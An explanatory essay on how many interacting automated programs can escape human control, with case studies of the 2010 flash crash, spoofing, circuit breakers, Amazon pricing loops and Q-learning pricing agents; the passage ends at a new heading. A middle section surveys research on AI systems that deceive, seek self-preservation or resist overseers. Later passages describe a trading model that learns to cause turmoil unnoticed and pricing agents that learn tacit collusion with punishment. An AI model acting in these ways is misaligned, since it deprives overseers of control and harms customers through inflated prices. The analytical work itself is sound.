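# Loss of human control through many interacting programs: why no one can predict what automated systems do together

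## What it means to lose control of many separate programs

A software agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each action. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term to anything from a heating controller, which turns on the boiler when the room cools, to a self-driving car. Companies and individuals run many such agents to trade shares, set prices, copy web pages and do office work, and these agents affect one another as well as the world. Each agent can pass its owner's checks and keep working as intended while the agents together do something nobody chose.

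*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from the electricity grid. Suppose a power company switches on its customers' car chargers and appliances by remote control at night, when demand is lowest. This makes good use of spare capacity if only one company does it, but if all of them do it independently, their programs are likely to choose the same time, say two in the morning, and switch on a vast number of high-power devices at once. The jump in demand can destabilise the grid even if none of the programs has a bug, and a blackout may take down the communication networks that the companies would need to switch the devices off again.

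A program counts as vetted if its owner, a platform or a regulator has tested or approved it individually before use. System-level behaviour is what a set of interacting programs does as a whole. Vetting every program does not rule out unwanted system-level behaviour, just as a traffic jam can form even when every car has passed inspection and no driver wants a jam.

Feedback loops and tight coupling are two kinds of connection between programs that make trouble more likely. In a feedback loop, a program's output returns, through other programs, as its own input. Chiodo and Müller give the example of a dinner party where the host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thought it rude to leave food on it, so the host kept serving and the guest kept eating. One of the two researchers, who was at the table, ended the meal by explaining each person's manners to the other.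 In tight coupling, the link between parts is so fast or direct that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone has time to step in, as when cars follow bumper to bumper and the first one brakes.

Darius and colleagues use "emergent" for behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce or explain from the single components. Not all system-level behaviour meets this condition. Anyone who had all the power companies' switching rules could work out the two o'clock surge in advance, but nobody has them all. Chiodo and Müller point out that no comprehensive register lists which algorithms are running where, and that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of programs. Ten programs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and vetting programs one at a time covers none of these pairs.

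### What control consists of

People who warn about losing control of AI seldom define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or any of several such states. No one can control faster-than-light travel, because it is not attainable, or a lottery win, because it is not reliable. No one controls the sunrise either, because it happens whatever people do. The paper calls whoever sets the goal an "entity", which can be a person, a firm or a loose research community, and calls whatever the entity uses to reach the goal its "system".

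They then list four requirements, and each can fail without any machine seeking power.

The entity must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change, as a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight. With separate programs, there may be no one to set goals for the whole system. Each power company can reset its own switching time, but spreading the load over the night is a goal for the whole grid, and no one has that goal unless an operator or regulator sets it. Similarly, the members of a deadlocked parliament have goals, but the parliament cannot adopt any.

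Control also requires a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A truck driver with the sun in his eyes fails at sensing, and one who brakes too late fails at intervening. Chin and colleagues illustrate a failure at deciding with a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The equipment works as it should, turning sound into louder sound, and the result is a howl. They draw on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which states that a good regulator needs a model of the thing it regulates. For a program that works among other programs, that model has to include the other programs, and its designer may not know that they exist.

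The third requirement is requisite variety, which comes from Ashby's work of 1956. The range, size and speed of the available responses must match those of the disturbances. A heater that copes with ordinary winters may be too weak for a blizzard, and a strong heater is useless if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. The number of disturbances alone can overwhelm a system. An office that easily handles one freedom-of-information request may miss every legal deadline when a thousand arrive at once. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, because an owner may never let the heater run at full power. Responses may also be unavailable at certain times. In 2014 the Swiss air force worked only business hours and had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside them.

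The last of these is sufficient alignment between goals. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. The goals need not be the same. A delivery company, for example, has no reason to care that its driver also wants to learn the guitar. If a kitchen assistant salts the food and the chef, not knowing this, salts it again, they ruin the meal even though both wanted it to be good. Two booksellers' repricing rules drove the price of a book past $23 million on Amazon, which Chin and colleagues class as the same sort of failure.

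The four requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues show with the Challenger disaster of 1986. The rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle could not cope with the cold, which is a lack of variety. But NASA launched in the cold because the goal of launching often had crowded out the goal of launching safely, which is misalignment. The scheme is therefore better for tracing how a failure came about than for assigning it to a single category. It is also very broad, since it counts a missed train as a small loss of control, and people disagree about whether failures among ordinary programs should be called that.

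Control belongs to someone in particular, and it exists at a particular level of goal. When a truck driver steals his load, he is in control and his employer is not. The second point can be written as a function, f(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" when system *s* can reliably bring about goal *g*. An entity controls *g* if some system available to it gives "yes". It may get "yes" for one goal and "no" for another, even when one goal is part of the other. For example, some of the Titanic's passengers lost their luggage and didn't arrive on time, but still achieved their larger goals of staying alive and reaching America.

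Whether control of the grid was lost therefore depends on which goal we consider. Each company achieved its aim of switching on at the quietest hour, but the grid operator failed to keep the supply steady. A household might wake to find its car charged but its lights not working, so only one of its goals was met.

Chin and colleagues built the framework around one entity facing an environment, and they leave for future work cases where several entities react to one another. Applying it to separate programs that interact, as in markets and networks, therefore means extending it.

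### The more usual meaning

Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" in a different sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

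Researchers who study loss of control look for machines that escape or resist their overseers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not of probability. They accept that developers could also lose control of an AI system that is merely unpredictable and seeks no power. They exclude this case because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from.

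Definitions of loss of control differ. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a survey of them, found that some require that there be no clear way back, while the European code does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios that are accidental, that involve many AI systems, or in which people cede control passively. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the stock-market flash crash of 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. The two meanings therefore overlap slightly, but on the usual view people lose control of the AI, while for Chin and colleagues they lose control of what they wanted, such as a steady supply of power. Disruption alone can cause this second kind of loss, without any machine gaining the control that people have lost.

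### From Wiener to structural risk

People have long worried that a machine could escape its supervisor's control by being faster than him, even if it isn't smarter. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that people can always intervene in the machines they make. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but that understanding can come long after the machine has finished its task, when it is too late to help. Similarly, a driver may recognize a danger and reach for the brake only after the car has hit a wall.

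Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is of little use without timely information. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his body about its position. Similarly, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His industrial example is what Chin and colleagues would call a sensing failure. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

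Wiener's examples mostly have one machine and one master. When there are many of each, a master can switch off only his own machine, and doing so may change very little. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain. To cover problems like this one, they added a "structural" perspective, which considers how a technology shapes the incentives and surroundings of everyone who uses it.

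Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. The trains ran as they should and nobody misused them. A more careful engineer can prevent many accidents, but a structural risk stays about the same after any one party reforms. If twenty power companies all switch at two o'clock and one moves to three, the surge at two hardly shrinks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, and suggest asking what made the slope so steep instead of what set it off.

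People can still be to blame for harm that has structural causes. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's second example does not fit that reading. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking on an Uber self-driving car before it killed a pedestrian in 2018. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and that pressure explains their decision but does not excuse it.

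### Unintended, unpredicted, unstoppable

Accounts of failures among many programs tend to combine three claims: that no one intended the outcome, that no one predicted it, and that no one could stop it. Any of these can be true without the others. When a popular programme ends on British television, so many people put the kettle on that demand for electricity jumps. Nobody intends the jump, but the industry can predict it from the broadcast schedules and have suppliers standing by. Nobody at the dinner party foresaw the loop, but a few words ended it. Someone with a weak heater can learn of a blizzard days ahead and still be unable to keep warm.

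The claims also need different evidence. The evidence for what the owners intended is the goals they gave their programs. Owners may want different things, so an outcome most of them would have rejected may suit one of them.

Prediction is harder to judge, because it is easy to mistake "no one predicted it" for "no one could have predicted it". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns that algorithms may collide in ways that the designers of each one cannot detect or measure at the outset. That may be true of each designer alone, but a regulator who had all the switching rules would still easily foresee the surge on the grid. The Primer also says developers have a significant responsibility to detect and dampen such collisions, which would make little sense if they were impossible to foresee.

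Whether the programs can be stopped depends largely on who tries, how fast they act, and what they have to give up to do it. An owner may have no switch, or may have one and, like Wiener's bottle manufacturer, learn too late that it was time to use it. An owner may also stop their own program at once while everyone else's keep running. The seven cases that follow, from trading programs to groups of AI agents, need testing against each of the three claims.

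## Trading programs and the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered within about half an hour, and no news explained either movement. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in several minutes. The Congressional Research Service report *High-Frequency Trading* counts this among the index's largest falls within a day. Programs placed most of the orders involved. Their owners had not planned the crash, and most did not gain from it.

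### How programs trade

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept and can stay in the book until it is matched. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. If the highest bid is for ten contracts and someone sells fifty at the market price, the other forty go to lower bids and the price drops. The fewer buy orders there are in the book, the further a sale of a given size pushes the price down. Many investors also place stop orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a chosen level.

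Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between their two prices. They try to avoid holding large positions overnight, or even for long during the day. High-frequency traders do similar work with programs that react within thousandths of a second, but they also accept other traders' offers when a price is about to move.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time, and investors who own shares sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where no trader has a duty to keep buying. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded it that week by how much they traded and held. Their high-frequency group had just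 16 accounts, which made up about 34% of the trading volume in the three days before the crash. Some 189 slower market makers made up another 10%.

Other programs link the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares behind it, arbitrage programs buy the E-mini and sell either the shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This usually keeps prices consistent, but it also spreads a fall from one market to the other within moments.

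### Half an hour in May

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures in the United States, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. Their staffs released joint findings on 30 September 2010, after a preliminary version in May, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted the summary of the findings, with event times to the second, in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). All times are New York time.

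Investors were nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. Officials told the New York Times that the company was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, which was of a widely used type, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had once before sold a block at least this large, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts of that block took more than five hours. This time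 the program finished in about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the E-mini price fell by about 3%. Arbitrage programs that bought the cheap E-minis sold SPY and shares, so prices in New York fell too.

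By 2:45:13 there were few buyers left who intended to hold their contracts. Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The joint report compares this to a game of hot potato. The value of waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

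The E-mini fell fastest at the end of its decline. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told regulators that the price dropped 12.75 points in the last 500 milliseconds or so, on the sale of 1,100 contracts. Stop orders for about 400 contracts caused the final 6 points of that drop, in five milliseconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It acts when a chain of stop orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points either way. During the pause, Kirilenko and colleagues explain, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carries out no trades until it has set a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

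The worst minutes for individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. Staff had to judge whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm with only one side of a deal, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

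Sell orders were then matched with quotes at which nobody had meant to trade. Market makers on the share exchanges had to show a buying and a selling price at all times, and those who didn't want to trade met the obligation with absurd prices, such as a cent or $100,000. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. More than 98% of the shares that changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away. Many came from small investors, some of whom had placed stop orders. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all the trades at these prices.

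### Why the selling sped up

The official account describes a feedback loop between the sell program and the fast traders:

1. The sell program measures how many contracts changed hands in the last minute and sells 9% of that number.
2. Fast traders buy some of these contracts, reach the small amount they are willing to hold, and sell again, often to one another.
3. Every resale adds to the volume, although no lasting buyer has taken the contract off the market.
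4. The sell program registers higher volume and sells faster.
5. The falling price sets off stop orders and drives buyers away, so each further sale moves the price more, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

A program that ties its selling rate to trading volume is meant to sell quickly only when many people are buying. Volume is a poor measure of demand, because ten contracts traded back and forth a hundred times add the same volume as a thousand contracts sold to a thousand pension funds.

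A simplified calculation shows how strong the loop can get. Suppose everyone else trades *B* contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and that traders resell each contract from the program *k* times within the minute. If *s* is what the program sells in one minute, its sales in the next are

*s*′ = 0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *k*) × *s*).

With *B* at 10,000 and no reselling, sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If traders resell each contract five times, sales settle at about 1,960, although demand from real buyers is no higher. Above roughly ten resales per contract, sales never settle and grow every minute until the order runs out or something else intervenes. The loop therefore depends on two settings with different owners, the seller's 9% and the fast traders' limits on their holdings. Neither setting looks dangerous to someone who examines only one of the programs.

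The program's actual pace partly fits this. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at more than twice that rate, because volume was still very high. But by then buyers had come back and prices were rising, so the speed of the program's selling cannot be the whole explanation.

### Who or what caused it

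CME Group (2010) objected to the official account the day after it came out. The fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million that traded that day. The fund made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The exchange said that the orders were legitimate and in line with normal practice, and that its markets "functioned properly" throughout. CME had an interest in saying so because it earns money from trading on its platform.

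But its figures are compatible with the official ones. The exchange compared the fund's sales with all trading, including the thousands of contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. The joint report used net trading. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those building them up bought only about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 is a little smaller than the 35,000 contracts that the fund's program sold. By this measure, the program's sales were large enough to account for the whole gap, though other traders would also have acted differently without them.

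The role of fast traders is less clear. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues first circulated *The Flash Crash* (2010) the day after the official report and revised it for years. The May 2014 version states that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash" but contributed to it. These traders normally take the last few offers at a price that is about to change, then post new ones at the next price. On a calm day, this speeds up small price movements by some milliseconds. When prices are already falling, it makes the fall steeper, which makes the traders' programs act even faster.

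The final version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, is more cautious. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how the fast traders' holdings moved with the price over the three days before the crash, and found that the relationship hardly changed during the fall. The fast traders together also never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. The slower market makers did change their pattern, but they kept the contracts they had bought in the first minutes until after the pause, while the fast traders were already selling theirs.

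Their behaviour could have contributed to the crash without changing, because a habit that is harmless in one setting can be harmful in another, as when drivers who follow closely on a dry road do the same on ice. The final version of the paper also draws no causal conclusions from that test, because prices and holdings influence each other. The data covered only completed trades, so orders that traders placed and then withdrew were missing.

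#### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

Such withdrawn orders were central to a criminal case. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house, on accusations of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. The CFTC (2015) said in its complaint that his "layering" program had run for over two hours just before the crash and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini. Hedgeweek reported that a court later found that the program's orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the book. He had changed them over 81,000 times that day, and they led to trades in only 81 contracts.

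Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In the civil case, he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He had faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention because he had helped the government identify other cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

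He pleaded guilty to spoofing, but a plea agreement is weak evidence about what moved the market. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the visible book, to the millisecond. They found the heavy imbalance that his orders would produce, but the orders were far from the current price, and imbalances that far away had little or no relationship to later price movements. They judged it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and found the official explanation consistent with the data. An analysis in farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, estimated that on most days his strategy moved the price by about the smallest possible step.

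The timing also counts against the charge, because his program's orders left the book at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began. The orders might already have weakened traders' confidence by then, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. If other programs were searching deep in the order book for signals, his orders might have frightened some traders off.

#### What the full records leave open

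The researchers in this dispute had better evidence than almost anyone who studies an accident. They had the time, price and size of every trade, and some of them had the account numbers or the complete order book. They still disagreed six years later, mostly about what would have happened if events had gone differently. The records contain what each program did but not its rules, which firms keep secret, so nobody can work out what it would have done if the fund had sold more slowly or Sarao had not traded that day. Aldrich and colleagues add that nobody can run the afternoon again, and that several causes acted at once.

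The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Officials and the exchange credit the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late just as the crash started, so traders were seeing increasingly stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The researchers suggest that traders may have come back because they could trust their data again, but they call this idea preliminary. The pause may also have had to come first.

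Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate how much the fast traders' habits cost the market makers, but they could not because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

Accounts of the crash disagree more about how to divide the blame than about the basic mechanism. Most include a thin market, a very large sale and programs that passed the selling pressure on. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

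Nobody seems to have intended the crash. Even Sarao wanted only small, profitable price movements, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen a collapse. But the general type of event was predictable. Two years earlier, the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang had published a model in which markets crash without any bad news. In the model, staying ready to buy costs market makers money, so they keep too little capacity for a sudden wave of sales.

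Any firm could switch off its own program during the crash, and many did. This was prudent for each firm but bad for the market, because the stopped programs were no longer buying. A firm's kill switch helps when one program is faulty, like the one that cost the broker Knight Capital over $400 million in 2012. In May 2010, the safeguard that stopped the crash, if any did, was the exchange's.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

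If interacting programs produced one such event, they may produce many that are too brief for people to notice. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Neil Johnson and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 sudden moves in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011. In each, the price ticked in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

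The statistics of these events changed at durations somewhat under a second. Johnson and colleagues noted that a person needs about this long to recognise a danger and react, and concluded that at shorter durations markets enter a phase in which only machines take part. In their model, many programs choose from only a few strategies, so they end up using the same one and push the price in the same direction.

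The count is more certain than this interpretation, because prices do not show who traded or whether several programs were reacting to one another. In a 2012 study of similar events, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon traced most of them to a type of order that lets a trader sweep through the offers on one exchange without first looking for better prices elsewhere. A single large order of this kind can empty a thin order book and produce ten ticks in a row without any feedback loop. The E-mini's last half-second of decline on 6 May, a fall of about 1.2%, was similar in size and speed. In that case the exchange could identify stop orders behind the final 6 points, and such orders do trigger one another. Without records of that kind, the 18,520 events show how often prices moved faster than people could react, but not how often interaction between programs was the reason.

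### The Treasury market in 2014 and crypto in 2025

On 15 October 2014 something similar happened in US government bonds, perhaps the most heavily traded securities in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back, with no news to account for it. Staff from five agencies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and both market regulators, published a joint report in July 2015 and found no single cause. They described a thinner order book, heavy trading by fast firms and an unusual amount of "self-trading", in which a firm is both buyer and seller, for instance because two of its programs trade with each other. Unlike in May 2010, no huge sell order preceded the move, and trading never broke down. Kirilenko and colleagues thought the episode suggested that such events may be part of a "new normal".

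The obvious trigger of the crypto crash of 10 October 2025 was President Trump's threat to impose additional tariffs of 100% on China. Prices fell, and many crypto traders had borrowed to enlarge their bets. When the collateral behind such a bet loses too much value, the exchange's program closes the position by selling it. Those sales lower the price further, which triggers more forced sales. Within a day, exchanges closed positions worth more than $19 billion, the most on record.

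The loop here ran through prices, while the 2010 loop also ran through volume. A design choice at Binance, the largest crypto exchange, added to the losses. Binance valued customers' collateral at the price on its own platform, where a token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had pledged the token lost their positions as a result, and Binance later paid compensation. Crypto exchanges have no common rule that pauses trading on all of them, and there were no official cancellations of trades like those in 2010.

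### Circuit breakers and their record

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows trading when a measured limit is crossed. US share markets already had one in May 2010, but it triggered only if the Dow fell by at least 10%, and the Dow fell less than that in the crash. Regulators later changed the system and now use two kinds of circuit breaker.

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

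The second kind applies to individual shares and funds. It sets a band around the average price of the last five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies, and the exchanges reject trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes. The band rules out sales of Accenture at one cent. The pause applies to everyone, replacing the separate decisions firms made in 2010 about when to withdraw.

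On 24 August 2015, US shares opened much lower after a sharp fall in China, and the single-share rule produced 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Arbitrage programs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they need current prices for the shares in the basket and the chance to trade both the fund and those shares. Because pauses started and ended at different times, many firms held back from trading, and some funds sold far below the value of what they owned. Each pause followed the rule, but together the pauses interfered with the trading that would have corrected these prices. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the S&P 500 never fell by 7%. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a pause.

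The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, with no repeat of the one-cent trades. The halts did not keep prices up, and the index closed about 12% lower on 16 March. Investors had real bad news that week, which a pause can't change. But a pause can give people time to check their data and bring back buyers who left because events moved too fast. This is why a five-second pause may have been enough in 2010, when nothing had happened to the companies themselves.

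A drawback of pauses is that traders who expect a halt after a 7% fall may rush to sell at 6%, which economists call the magnet effect. Four halts in one month are too few to establish how strong this effect is.

### Trading with AI

The programs of 2010 followed rules that a person had written, even if other people could not see them. Newer systems learn their rules from data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, published an assessment of AI in finance. The committee worried that many firms could come to rely on the same few models or data sources, take similar positions and sell at the same time. This would be a correlated failure, in which many programs make the same mistake at once because they share a design or an input.

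The committee also considered a trading model that learns that turmoil is profitable and starts to act in ways that make turmoil more likely, without its managers intending or knowing it. The committee treated this as a possibility to prepare for and did not report a case. Earlier, in October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times, but possibly faster and more volatile under stress. It advised regulators to review their circuit breakers with this in mind.

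The events of 2010 suggest that a crash involving learned models would be even harder to investigate. Investigators in 2010 did not have the rules of the programs involved, but the firms could have handed them over. A firm that uses a learned model may not be able to say what its program would have done if the price had been a little higher.

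## Pricing programs that push prices up together

Shops and petrol stations also use programs whose interaction determines what customers pay. The simplest case on record involved two programs, each with one line of arithmetic.

In April 2011 a biology lab at Berkeley wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic that had gone out of print. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at well over a million dollars each. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he worked out the sellers' pricing rules by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and charged more so that it could buy profnath's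 to fill an order and still make a profit.

The product of the two multipliers is 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% each cycle. A book that starts at $100 costs 100 × 1.268ⁿ dollars after *n* cycles and reaches the peak of $23,698,655.93 after about 52 cycles, or less than eight weeks at one cycle a day. Eisen's figures fit this rule very well. On his second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57, and eight more cycles raise that to the peak on 18 April.

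Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price is fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and the price then stays there. If two sellers both used profnath's rule, their prices would fall by about a third of a percent per cycle. Prices keep rising only if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and someone who vets one program knows only one of the multipliers. Vetting a single program could have missed the selling loop in the flash crash for the same reason.

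This loop was easy to stop. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed the price. The next day its copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's rule brought its own copy down to $134.97. A built-in maximum price would have prevented the problem. But a price that stays a fifth too high is harder to spot than one this extreme, and people may never notice it.

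### How a program can learn to keep prices up

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether programs could arrive at such prices without being told to. They simulated a market with two firms whose products are similar but not identical, so the firm that charges more loses only some of its customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms compete for a single period, both charge about 1.47. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

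Both firms would prefer the monopoly price, at which each earns 0.34 a period instead of 0.22, but each is then tempted to undercut the other. Under the demand formula, a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns 0.41, a gain of about 0.07, while the rival earns 0.20. If the rival responds and both spend even one period at the competitive price, the firm that cut its price loses about 0.11 compared with the monopoly profit, which is more than it gained. Firms that keep prices high because they expect cuts to be punished in this way, without making an agreement, engage in tacit collusion. Many economists consider the punishment essential to the definition, so high prices alone are not enough.

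The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. Fifteen possible prices make 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After each period the program updates one cell, for the situation it was in and the price it chose:

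new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. δ, which was 0.95, determines how much the next period's profit counts compared with this one's. Suppose α is 0.15, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the new row is 6. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15, where 5.7 is δ times the best estimate in the new row. Because the update includes this term, a price that earns a lot today but provokes a price war tomorrow ends up with a low value. The programs chose prices at random at first, but over time they more often chose the price with the highest value in the row.

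Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Profits settled 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. When both programs in the main experiment settled on the same constant price, that price was most often 1.78. Profits settled 64% of the way with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program typically responded by cutting its own price 13%, from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their starting level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other for a price cut, profits fell almost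 to the competitive level.

Each program had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When the researchers paired the programs with others from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before it climbed again. Testing either program against a different rival would therefore have given a misleading result about how the original pair behaved together.

### Petrol stations in Germany

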